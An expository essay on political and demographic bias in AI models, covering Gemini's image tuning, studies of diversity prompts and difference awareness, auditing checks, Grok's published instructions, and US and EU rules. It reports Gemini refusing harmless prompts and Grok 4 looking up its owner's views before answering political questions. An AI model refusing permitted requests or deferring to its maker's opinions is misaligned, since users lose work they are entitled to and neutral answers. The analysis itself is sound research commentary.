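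Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in the blog post *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned Gemini's image generation to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want images of people of only one ethnicity.

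Raghavan writes that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He says the app should have accurately followed prompts that specify a person's ethnicity, such as a Black teacher or a white vet, and prompts that ask for people in a particular historical or cultural setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

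Google wanted Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from everywhere, but the training or instructions that did this also changed images Google didn't mean to change. The same tuning made Gemini's dog walkers differ from those in its training images, which Google intended, and made its German soldiers of the 1940s differ from the historical ones, which was a defect.

Raghavan published the exceptions only after the failure, and outsiders can't tell from his post whether Google had decided on them beforehand. The post also doesn't explain how Google did the tuning or how often it went wrong. But his account is plausible, since Google had no obvious reason to want inaccurate pictures of Vikings.

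Google first switched the feature off and promised to test it extensively before switching it back on. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing in a note to staff, according to Michigan Public (2024). The testing included red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. These steps are sensible, because a red team asked to look for historical errors would probably have tried Vikings or soldiers within a few minutes.

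### Measuring the loss of historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure this kind of failure in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). They tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion because Gemini's pictures of people were unavailable at the time. Their test used 756 groups of people in historical events, 600 for race and 156 for gender. GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders took part. Two people checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93 per cent of the labels correct.

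The researchers asked each program for the faces of representative people in the group, first with no mention of diversity. Then they added one of two phrases from earlier research. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other suggested that anyone could have the role regardless of race. A classifier labelled the faces in each picture, using seven racial categories. One of the scores is the share of categories that the picture gets right:

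accuracy = (categories correctly shown + categories correctly absent) / 7

If everyone at an event was white and a picture of it shows white, Black and East Asian people, the picture correctly includes one of the seven racial categories and correctly leaves out four. Its accuracy is therefore 5/7, or 71 per cent.

| DALL-E 3, race | Accuracy | Excess diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No phrase added | 64.90% | 18.98% |
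| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.63% | 28.44% |
| Role open to anyone | 56.39% | 31.01% |

Excess diversity is the number of racial categories shown in a picture minus the true number, expressed as a percentage of seven. The added phrases raised this excess from about 1.3 categories per picture to 2.0 or 2.2. The number of wrong categories per picture rose from about 2.5 to about 3. Stable Diffusion lost less accuracy, falling from 63.70 per cent to 60.79 or 58.56 per cent.

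Accuracy did drop, but by less than one might expect from the Gemini pictures, mainly because DALL-E 3's pictures were already inaccurate without the added phrases. The face classifier probably caused some of the errors in every row. DALL-E 3 followed the added phrase, so the mistake lies with any developer who adds such a phrase to every request regardless of subject.

Wan and colleagues then tried a more selective method. A language model read relevant Wikipedia passages and added facts to the prompt about who took part before DALL-E 3 generated the image. With the diversity phrases still in place, accuracy rose to between 68 and 70 per cent, higher than with no phrase. Telling the language model to think step by step, without giving it any facts, brought accuracy back only to about 63 to 65 per cent. The comparison favours the Wikipedia method because the researchers retrieved its passages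 in the same way as those they had used to label the correct answers. Still, it suggests that a developer can limit overshoot without abandoning the correction.

### Models that ignore real differences

Ordinary fairness tests are bad at detecting overshoot because most of them give higher scores to models that treat every group the same. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* found that a model could pass 32 of 37 earlier tests by ignoring group differences. But some questions have different answers for different groups. For example, the American military draft applies to men but not women. According to the paper, Claude wrongly described military fitness requirements as the same for both sexes.

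The team built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer depends on distinguishing between two groups, and in the other half it is that the groups are the same in the relevant way. Four sets are descriptive and ask about facts: religious populations, who is over-represented in an occupation, when American law allows different treatment, and which religious groups could claim asylum because of persecution. The other four are normative and ask which of two assumptions or phrases is more harmful, whether an occupation should make more effort to recruit a group, and who should avoid wearing another culture's dress.

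Two scores summarize the answers:

difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + E)

N is the number of questions that require distinguishing between groups, A is how many of those the model gets right, and E is the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly picks one group. Random guessing scores a third on both measures.

An invented example shows why a developer needs both measures. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 difference questions right and wrongly picks a group on 200 of 1,000 equal-treatment questions. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. The developer adds an instruction to be unbiased, and the model then gets 300 difference questions right and wrongly picks a group on 50 equal-treatment questions. Contextual awareness rises to 300/350 = 0.86, and accuracy on equal-treatment questions rises from 80 to 95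 per cent. A conventional test would show a clear improvement, but difference awareness has fallen by half, to 0.30.

The team tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness tests, BBQ and DiscrimEval. BBQ checks whether a model fills in missing information with a stereotype, and DiscrimEval checks whether it makes the same decisions about people from different groups. On the new questions, both models rarely scored above 0.75 for either difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but no higher difference awareness, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

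Four common debiasing prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every test. The drop was larger on the normative questions, but how bad that is depends on whether one accepts the answers scored as correct. A model loses a point for answering that extra recruitment of Black managers is unnecessary, and some people would agree with that answer. The descriptive questions are stronger evidence of a defect. In some cases, a model correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation, then changed its answer to neither sex when instructed to be fair. Everyone should be able to agree that this is a mistake, whatever they think the proportion ought to be.

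### Tests for residue and overshoot

A developer or an outside auditor could run four checks for these failures. The table shows how they apply to the invented surgeon correction, which was meant to make 45 to 55 per cent of surgeons in stories women, except in stories set in the past.

| Check | Sign of a pass | Sign of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe the association indirectly: ask the model to choose between two equal applicants for a surgical post, one of whom played for a women's rugby team and the other for a men's | It chooses each about equally often | It usually chooses the one from the men's team |
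| Test prompts outside the scope: ask for a story about surgeons in a hospital in 1850 | Nearly all the surgeons are men | About half are women |
| Separate factual from normative questions: ask what share of surgeons are women, and whether a hospital should prefer men | It gives 30 per cent, and says no | It gives 50 per cent, or says yes |
| Reverse the direction: ask for stories about nurses | The share of men rises towards half | The share of women rises further |

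The indirect check needs a baseline, because almost any change to a prompt moves a model's answers a little. Like Abdullah and Orji, an auditor can also vary something irrelevant, such as whether the applicant likes red or blue, and count only differences clearly larger than those this produces. The auditor should also present the applicants both separately and together, since Kondapally and colleagues got different results from the two. For the political correction, which was meant to stop the model endorsing a side, the auditor could have it mark equally good essays for and against a larger welfare state. If the model consistently gives one side higher marks, the correction has left some bias in place, even if the model never states a preference.

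Prompts outside the correction's scope need many tests, because a model that makes no mistakes in n independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). If a model writes a hundred historical stories without a mistake, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or 30,000 mistakes in a million requests. Someone other than the correction's designers should choose some of the prompts, because the designers are likely to test the exceptions they already thought of. Refusals should count as failures, as they did for Gemini. In the political case, the model should still write one party's argument when a user asks for it and correct a false unemployment figure.

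Factual and normative results need separate scores because an average can hide a serious problem. A model that answers 95 per cent of normative questions and 55 per cent of factual ones correctly would average 75 per cent, the same as a model that scores 75 per cent on both. Only the first model's correction is probably interfering with its factual answers. Comparing that model's factual scores before and after the correction would show whether it is.

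The reversed check tests whether the correction method follows the developer's stated principle. If the principle is equal representation, the method should put more men in stories about nurses as well as more women in stories about surgeons. For Gemini, an auditor could have asked for a Black veterinarian and a white one and checked whether the app drew both. For the political correction, an auditor can swap the parties in a question and check whether the model is just as willing to answer.

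A developer can also reverse the method itself. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* tested prompts encouraging models to notice group differences. These raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models also distinguished between groups when they shouldn't. The prompts pushed all the answers one way or the other, and neither kind helped the models recognize when a difference mattered. If a surgeon correction works the same way, weakening it to fix the stories set in 1850 would also reduce the share of women in the modern ones. The developer would need a method that can distinguish between the two settings.

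A failure on the reversed check isn't always a defect. A developer might want more women surgeons in stories because hospitals used to exclude women, and see no matching reason to want more male nurses. That position is coherent, but its target isn't equal representation, and the developer should state the target the model actually follows.

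## Whether unexplained gaps show the developers' own values

When a developer gives no reason for a gap, critics often conclude that the model expresses what the developer believes. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model that nobody had interfered with would match its corpus.
2. This model doesn't match its corpus.
3. So somebody interfered with it.
4. People who change a model's values change them towards their own.

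The first step is not true in general, because a model can amplify a tendency in its training data without anyone intending it, as happened with the photograph-labelling program that Zhao and colleagues studied.

Most developers don't release their corpora, so critics often compare a model with the public or the political centre instead of with its training text. A model can lean left of the public and still match its corpus. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset they examined. To avoid any bias in their classifiers, they also counted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, and found an imbalance in the same direction in the three pretraining datasets they checked. The developer of a left-leaning model may therefore not have changed its political leaning.

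The third step is true of nearly every assistant, since developers post-train them. It holds whether a developer pushed a political view or only taught the model to answer questions. So the charge depends mostly on the last step, that people who change a model's values move them towards their own.

### Side effects that look like ideology

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can make it lean the same way across many unrelated subjects, so a consistent lean could be accidental. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) demonstrated this effect with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned one version on 200 economics questions with answers that favoured free markets and fiscal conservatism, a second on left-leaning answers to the same questions, and a third on balanced answers. The answers were in dry academic prose and stayed on economics.

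They then asked all the versions about other subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A language model scored the political lean of each answer, and the team subtracted the original GPT-4.1's score. On average, the left-leaning version moved 0.17 to the left and the right-leaning version 0.19 to the right. Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved. Even the version trained on balanced answers was to the right of the original model.

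Another version was trained on just 50 answers about hiring, performance reviews and conflicts at work, written in the style of a personnel consultant who explains individual complaints in terms of wider structures. It moved 0.15 to the left on the unrelated subjects, nearly as far as the version trained on left-leaning economics. A company that trained a model this way would have picked the answers to suit its personnel department's work, but an outsider who later found the model leaning left on criminal justice could easily mistake this for the company's politics.

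The personnel answers do reflect somebody's values about how to treat employees, for example in performance reviews, but those values don't amount to a view about prisons. Graham and colleagues think the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and then answers other questions as that person would.

The effect was weaker in other conditions. In Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, the shifts were 0.09 to the left and 0.04 to the right. When the team mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning version kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning version differed significantly from the original in only two of ten categories. Large developers use post-training data that is much more varied than 200 economics answers, so side effects of this kind may be smaller in their models.

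Still, a broad lean is weak evidence of motive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer trained its own politics into a model. Suppose also that doing so would produce a broad lean 80 per cent of the time, and that ordinary training would produce one 50 per cent of the time. Once an audit finds the lean, the chance becomes

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.41

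These numbers are invented, but suspicion can't rise much if innocent causes produce the same result almost as often.

Critics may do better to complain that the developer didn't check for gaps than to allege hidden ideology. Graham and colleagues put five training examples into the original model's prompt and found that its answers usually moved in the direction that fine-tuning would later take them. The test underestimated the size of the shift and missed some subjects altogether, but it takes little effort. Skipping it is careless, but it doesn't reveal a developer's political views.

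### The people who rate the answers

Post-training on human judgements involves another group of people, whom the developer hires to compare answers. The main early evidence about their influence comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research opinion surveys. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans.

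For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of a group that chose them. Their measure is

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of possible answers. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times steps moved that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a group splits evenly between the first two. If a model always gives the second answer, half of the probability has to move one step, so W is 0.5 and alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. If the model always gives the fourth answer, W is 2.5 and alignment is 0.17.

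The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

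Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. The ranking of groups by how closely the model matched them did change that way, but text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less well than davinci did, including liberals. Much of the change was a loss of variety, which made the model more like a caricature of a liberal than like actual liberals. It usually put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one answer, while the members of any real group disagree with each other. Its approval of Joe Biden, for instance, was above 99 per cent.

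The models text-davinci-003 and its relatives best matched groups similar to the people OpenAI reported hiring to rate answers for InstructGPT, an earlier project. Those raters were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. If the raters caused the shift, the model expressed their opinions, which OpenAI's staff may not have shared or known about. OpenAI would still have been responsible for whom it hired and what it told them to look for.

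Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating the resemblance as proof, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. Two of their other results also count against explaining the gaps by the raters' views alone. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly, including base models that no rater had influenced. AI21's model trained on human feedback stayed close to the base models, scoring 0.780 for conservatives and 0.788 for liberals.

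Later work with the same questions found smaller differences between groups. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports results for five newer models, which averaged 85.1 for people aged 18 to 29 and 82.7 for people over 65, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 and 92.1, while OLMo 2, a much smaller model, scored 68.9 and 62.1. These models gave their estimates of the answers in words, whereas Santurkar and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so some of the improvement may come from the method.

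Graham and colleagues also used OpinionQA. GPT-4.1's partisan score was 0.05 before fine-tuning, 0.07 after left-leaning fine-tuning and 0.01 after right-leaning fine-tuning. The directions of these shifts confirm their main result, but the shifts are so small that an auditor relying on this survey alone might have missed them.

A model can also keep a political lean after researchers try to remove it. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) describes models trained on the known opinions of particular Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters to answer as they would. The models remained worse at representing people in the centre and on the right than people on the left. The researchers wanted accurate right-wing answers and trained for them, so the shortfall can't show what they valued.

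### Borrowed answers

Many developers fine-tune their models on answers from another company's model. This is cheaper than paying people, and it transfers some of the other model's values. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, for example, Llama picked up neutrality on immigration from GPT-3.5. Critics would be wrong to attribute such values to the new model's developer.

Borrowing of this kind might help explain a result in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), which tested how well models predict survey answers in the United States and China. DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, was better than models such as GPT-4o at predicting what American Democrats and liberals think. It was worse at predicting the views of Chinese people with low incomes or no college degree on capitalism. English-language web text is another possible explanation, since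 educated and politically active people presumably write more of it. If a model's values came mainly from the people who built it, one would expect a Chinese model to predict the views of Chinese workers better than those of American liberals, although predicting a group's opinion isn't the same as favouring it.

### Models from different countries and companies

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of models by origin. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, from heads of state to activists, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. A typical prompt was "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very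 negative to very positive.

The team labelled the figures with 61 tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings by tag. This method avoids some problems of questionnaires, because users do ask chatbots about politicians and the first prompt doesn't force the model to take a side.

A single dimension, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation. The results differed with both the language of the prompt and the region where the developer was based. Compared with Chinese models answering in Chinese, American models answering in English gave higher ratings mainly to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models gave higher ratings mainly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

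Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to figures associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was more favourable to central planning and Alibaba's to sustainability and disadvantaged groups.

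Buyl and colleagues inferred the creators' ideology from the company and its country, without measuring the views of anybody who built the models. They also didn't measure any training text, so the study can't show a gap between a model and its corpus. They write that they did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, describes it as suggesting that models adopt the perspectives of the companies and countries that build them, but "adopt" implies a cause that the study's design can't establish.

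Some of the results don't fit the title well. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled xAI's, while Meta's resembled Google's. Few people who follow these companies would group their politics that way. Gemini may simply have been unusual.

The regional differences could have several other explanations. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, argue from six studies that governments already influence models by controlling the media, because what the media publish ends up in training data. If state newspapers supply much of the text in a language, a developer anywhere could train on it and get a model that favours that state in that language. Buyl and colleagues in effect reply that the developer's region mattered as well as the language, so design choices must play some part. But they count selecting training text as a design choice, and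 a company may use more local text simply because it has local customers.

Law and commerce can also explain gaps. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese model's caution about activists may reflect the government's preferences, whatever its engineers believe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu aims its model at the domestic market, while Alibaba wants to do well in international rankings. These goals could lead the companies to build different models even if everyone at both had the same politics.

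Each model also rated its own descriptions. If one model rates mild praise as neutral and another rates it as positive, identical descriptions could get different scores. Having one judge rate all the descriptions would remove this problem, but the scores would then depend on that judge's own leanings.

The clearest match between a developer's values and a model's comes from Teuken, a German model. Its makers wanted it to reflect European values better than models centred on English do, and in French and Spanish it stood out at the pluralist end of the scale. But they had already announced this aim, so the ratings did not reveal it.

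### When the model matches its corpus

A model can match its corpus and still express its developer's values, because the developer chose the corpus. In the invented welfare-state example, the developer could delete 200 of the 300 supporting documents, leaving 100 on each side. The corpus's score would fall from 0.5 to 0, and a model that mirrors it would also score 0. An auditor comparing the two would find no gap, even though the developer had deliberately changed the model's stance.

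Elon Musk, who owns xAI, announced a plan along these lines in June 2025. Business Today (2025) quotes him as posting that a new version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors. According to The Decoder, xAI would then retrain the model on the result because Musk thought uncorrected data contained too much "garbage". He invited users to send in "divisive facts", meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true.

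Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". He thought, in effect, that Grok matched its training text too closely and that the text was wrong about the world. That is a coherent reason for a correction, and newspapers do make mistakes. But he didn't say in his announcement how to tell an error from an opinion he disliked. An auditor couldn't tell them apart by comparing Grok with the rewritten corpus either, and would have to compare the new corpus with the old.

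### Grok's published instructions

xAI also changed Grok's system instructions, which it publishes, so outsiders could compare a declared intervention with its effects. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, the company told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as PolitiFact reports. The claims had to be well substantiated, according to Fortune (2025).

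The New York Times tested Grok's answers as xAI changed its instructions. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Musk had said openly what he wanted, yet the updates achieved only part of it. Anyone who inferred his politics from Grok's answers on abortion would have been wrong.

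A few days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered a political question. The published instructions didn't tell Grok to do this, as The Decoder points out, so the searches are weaker evidence for the charge than they seem. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said (quoted in Willison, 2025). Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had already suggested much the same. If they are right, Grok repeated its owner's views although nobody had trained or told it to.

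xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis. According to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*, it specifically tells Grok not to rely on the views of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company evidently regarded the agreement with its owner as a defect, or at least as an embarrassment.

xAI's publication of Grok's instructions made this easier to investigate, but the published record was incomplete. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a line telling it not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Willison found that the line was missing from xAI's published history of Grok's instructions. Earlier that year, in February, an xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change but called it unauthorized.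 That instruction reflected one employee's judgement, and it's harder to say whether it reflected the company's.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic publish longer statements of how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view by default, to describe the significant positions on contested questions fairly, and to have no agenda of their own. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum, to use neutral terms, and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues.

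Both companies have also tested for political bias. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics and looked for signs such as the model stating political opinions as its own or covering only one side. It estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed such signs. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposite political sides, and rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94 per cent of them. Each company wrote its own test and used a language model to grade the answers, so these figures are more useful for tracking a company's progress than for determining whether its models are neutral.

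These documents can explain some gaps. If a corpus scores 0.5 on the welfare state and Claude scores close to zero because it declines to take sides, Anthropic's stated aim explains the gap well. Anthropic's report also connects that aim to a particular stage of training by listing the traits Anthropic rewarded there, including answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

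Most gaps are more specific than the developers' stated aims. Neither company's document sets a share of women for stories about surgeons, so an unexpectedly high share could be a side effect of training or someone's interpretation of a general fairness principle. The bias tests don't help determine which, because they compare answers with an ideal of even-handedness, not with the training text. Neither company releases its training text, so outsiders can't measure the gap.

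| Developer | What it has published | What an outsider can find out about a gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allen Institute for AI (Olmo 3) | Training data, base model, checkpoints | Its size and the stage where it arose, but often not whether anyone wanted it |
| xAI (Grok) | System instructions, with omissions | Which answers changed after a new instruction |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, results of its own bias test | Whether the general aim is consistent with the answers |
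| Anthropic | Constitution, results of its own bias test, some traits used in training | The same, and for political neutrality a likely cause |

A developer that is silent about a gap may not know the gap exists. Xu and colleagues note that commercial developers disclose very little about their training data, so silence about one gap is not unusual. Silence is more suspicious if an auditor has shown the developer the measurement and the developer has the records to explain it but won't.

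### American and European rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and put historical accuracy, science and objectivity first. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in their output unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. The order's examples of what to avoid include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, plainly a reference to Gemini's pictures.

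Under the order, answers to factual questions should match the world, and answers to political questions should match a stated ideal of neutrality. Neither standard depends on the training corpus. If a developer trains a model on left-leaning text and does nothing about the lean, the model seems to break the first half of the neutrality principle, because it isn't neutral, but satisfy the second, because the developer hasn't intentionally encoded anything. Measuring the gap between the model's values and its training text wouldn't resolve this, because the second half depends on the developer's intention.

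Guidance issued by the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 tells agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to ask sellers for documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards, which summarize how a developer built and tested a model. Agencies can also ask for more detail, such as information about training and bias tests. The order lets sellers show that they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing system instructions, specifications or evaluations. A company may therefore find it easier to comply by documenting a value than by proving that its model has none.

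Buyl and colleagues warned before the order was issued that governments could abuse neutrality rules, because nobody can define neutrality without taking a position. The order gives their warning some support. It names only one "ideological dogma", diversity, equity and inclusion, and treats systemic racism and unconscious bias as ideological concepts, although social scientists study both as matters of fact. A later president could name different dogmas and keep the rest of the wording.

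The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The obligation has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to cover older ones. The summary lists the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and covers text that other models wrote. The rule is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

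The rule doesn't require the summary to measure any values, and it sets no standard for them. An auditor couldn't calculate a gap from the summary either, because it lists domains without including their text. But an auditor could use the list to choose a better stand-in for the real training text, or to estimate a corpus's lean from its news outlets, as Ceron and colleagues did in their check without a classifier. The information about model-written text could also show that a company had trained its model on answers from another company's model.

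### Whether disclosure is enough

Ceron and colleagues think that documenting training data matters more than making it neutral, so they would probably prefer a more detailed version of the European approach. They suggest that policymakers could require developers to explain particular choices in selecting data. This would help when the motive behind a gap is unclear, because an auditor could see whether a filter had a political purpose before arguing about its effects.

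Buyl and colleagues also prefer transparency to enforced neutrality. They want people to consider a model's ideology as well as its price when choosing one, and they want regulators to prevent a few models from dominating. Competition makes disclosure more useful, since a reader who dislikes one model's stated values can use another.

Disclosing a value choice doesn't make it legitimate. If a developer published an instruction to describe one religion as inferior, people could trace the insults to it, but the instruction would still be wrong. Many people affected by a model also didn't choose it. Even if the bias in an employer's model is documented, a job applicant can't switch to a different model, and someone reading a news summary may not know which model wrote it.

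Disclosure can also be too general to support criticism. A company that promises "fairness" has disclosed a value, but people who disagree about how often a model should describe surgeons as women could all accept that promise.
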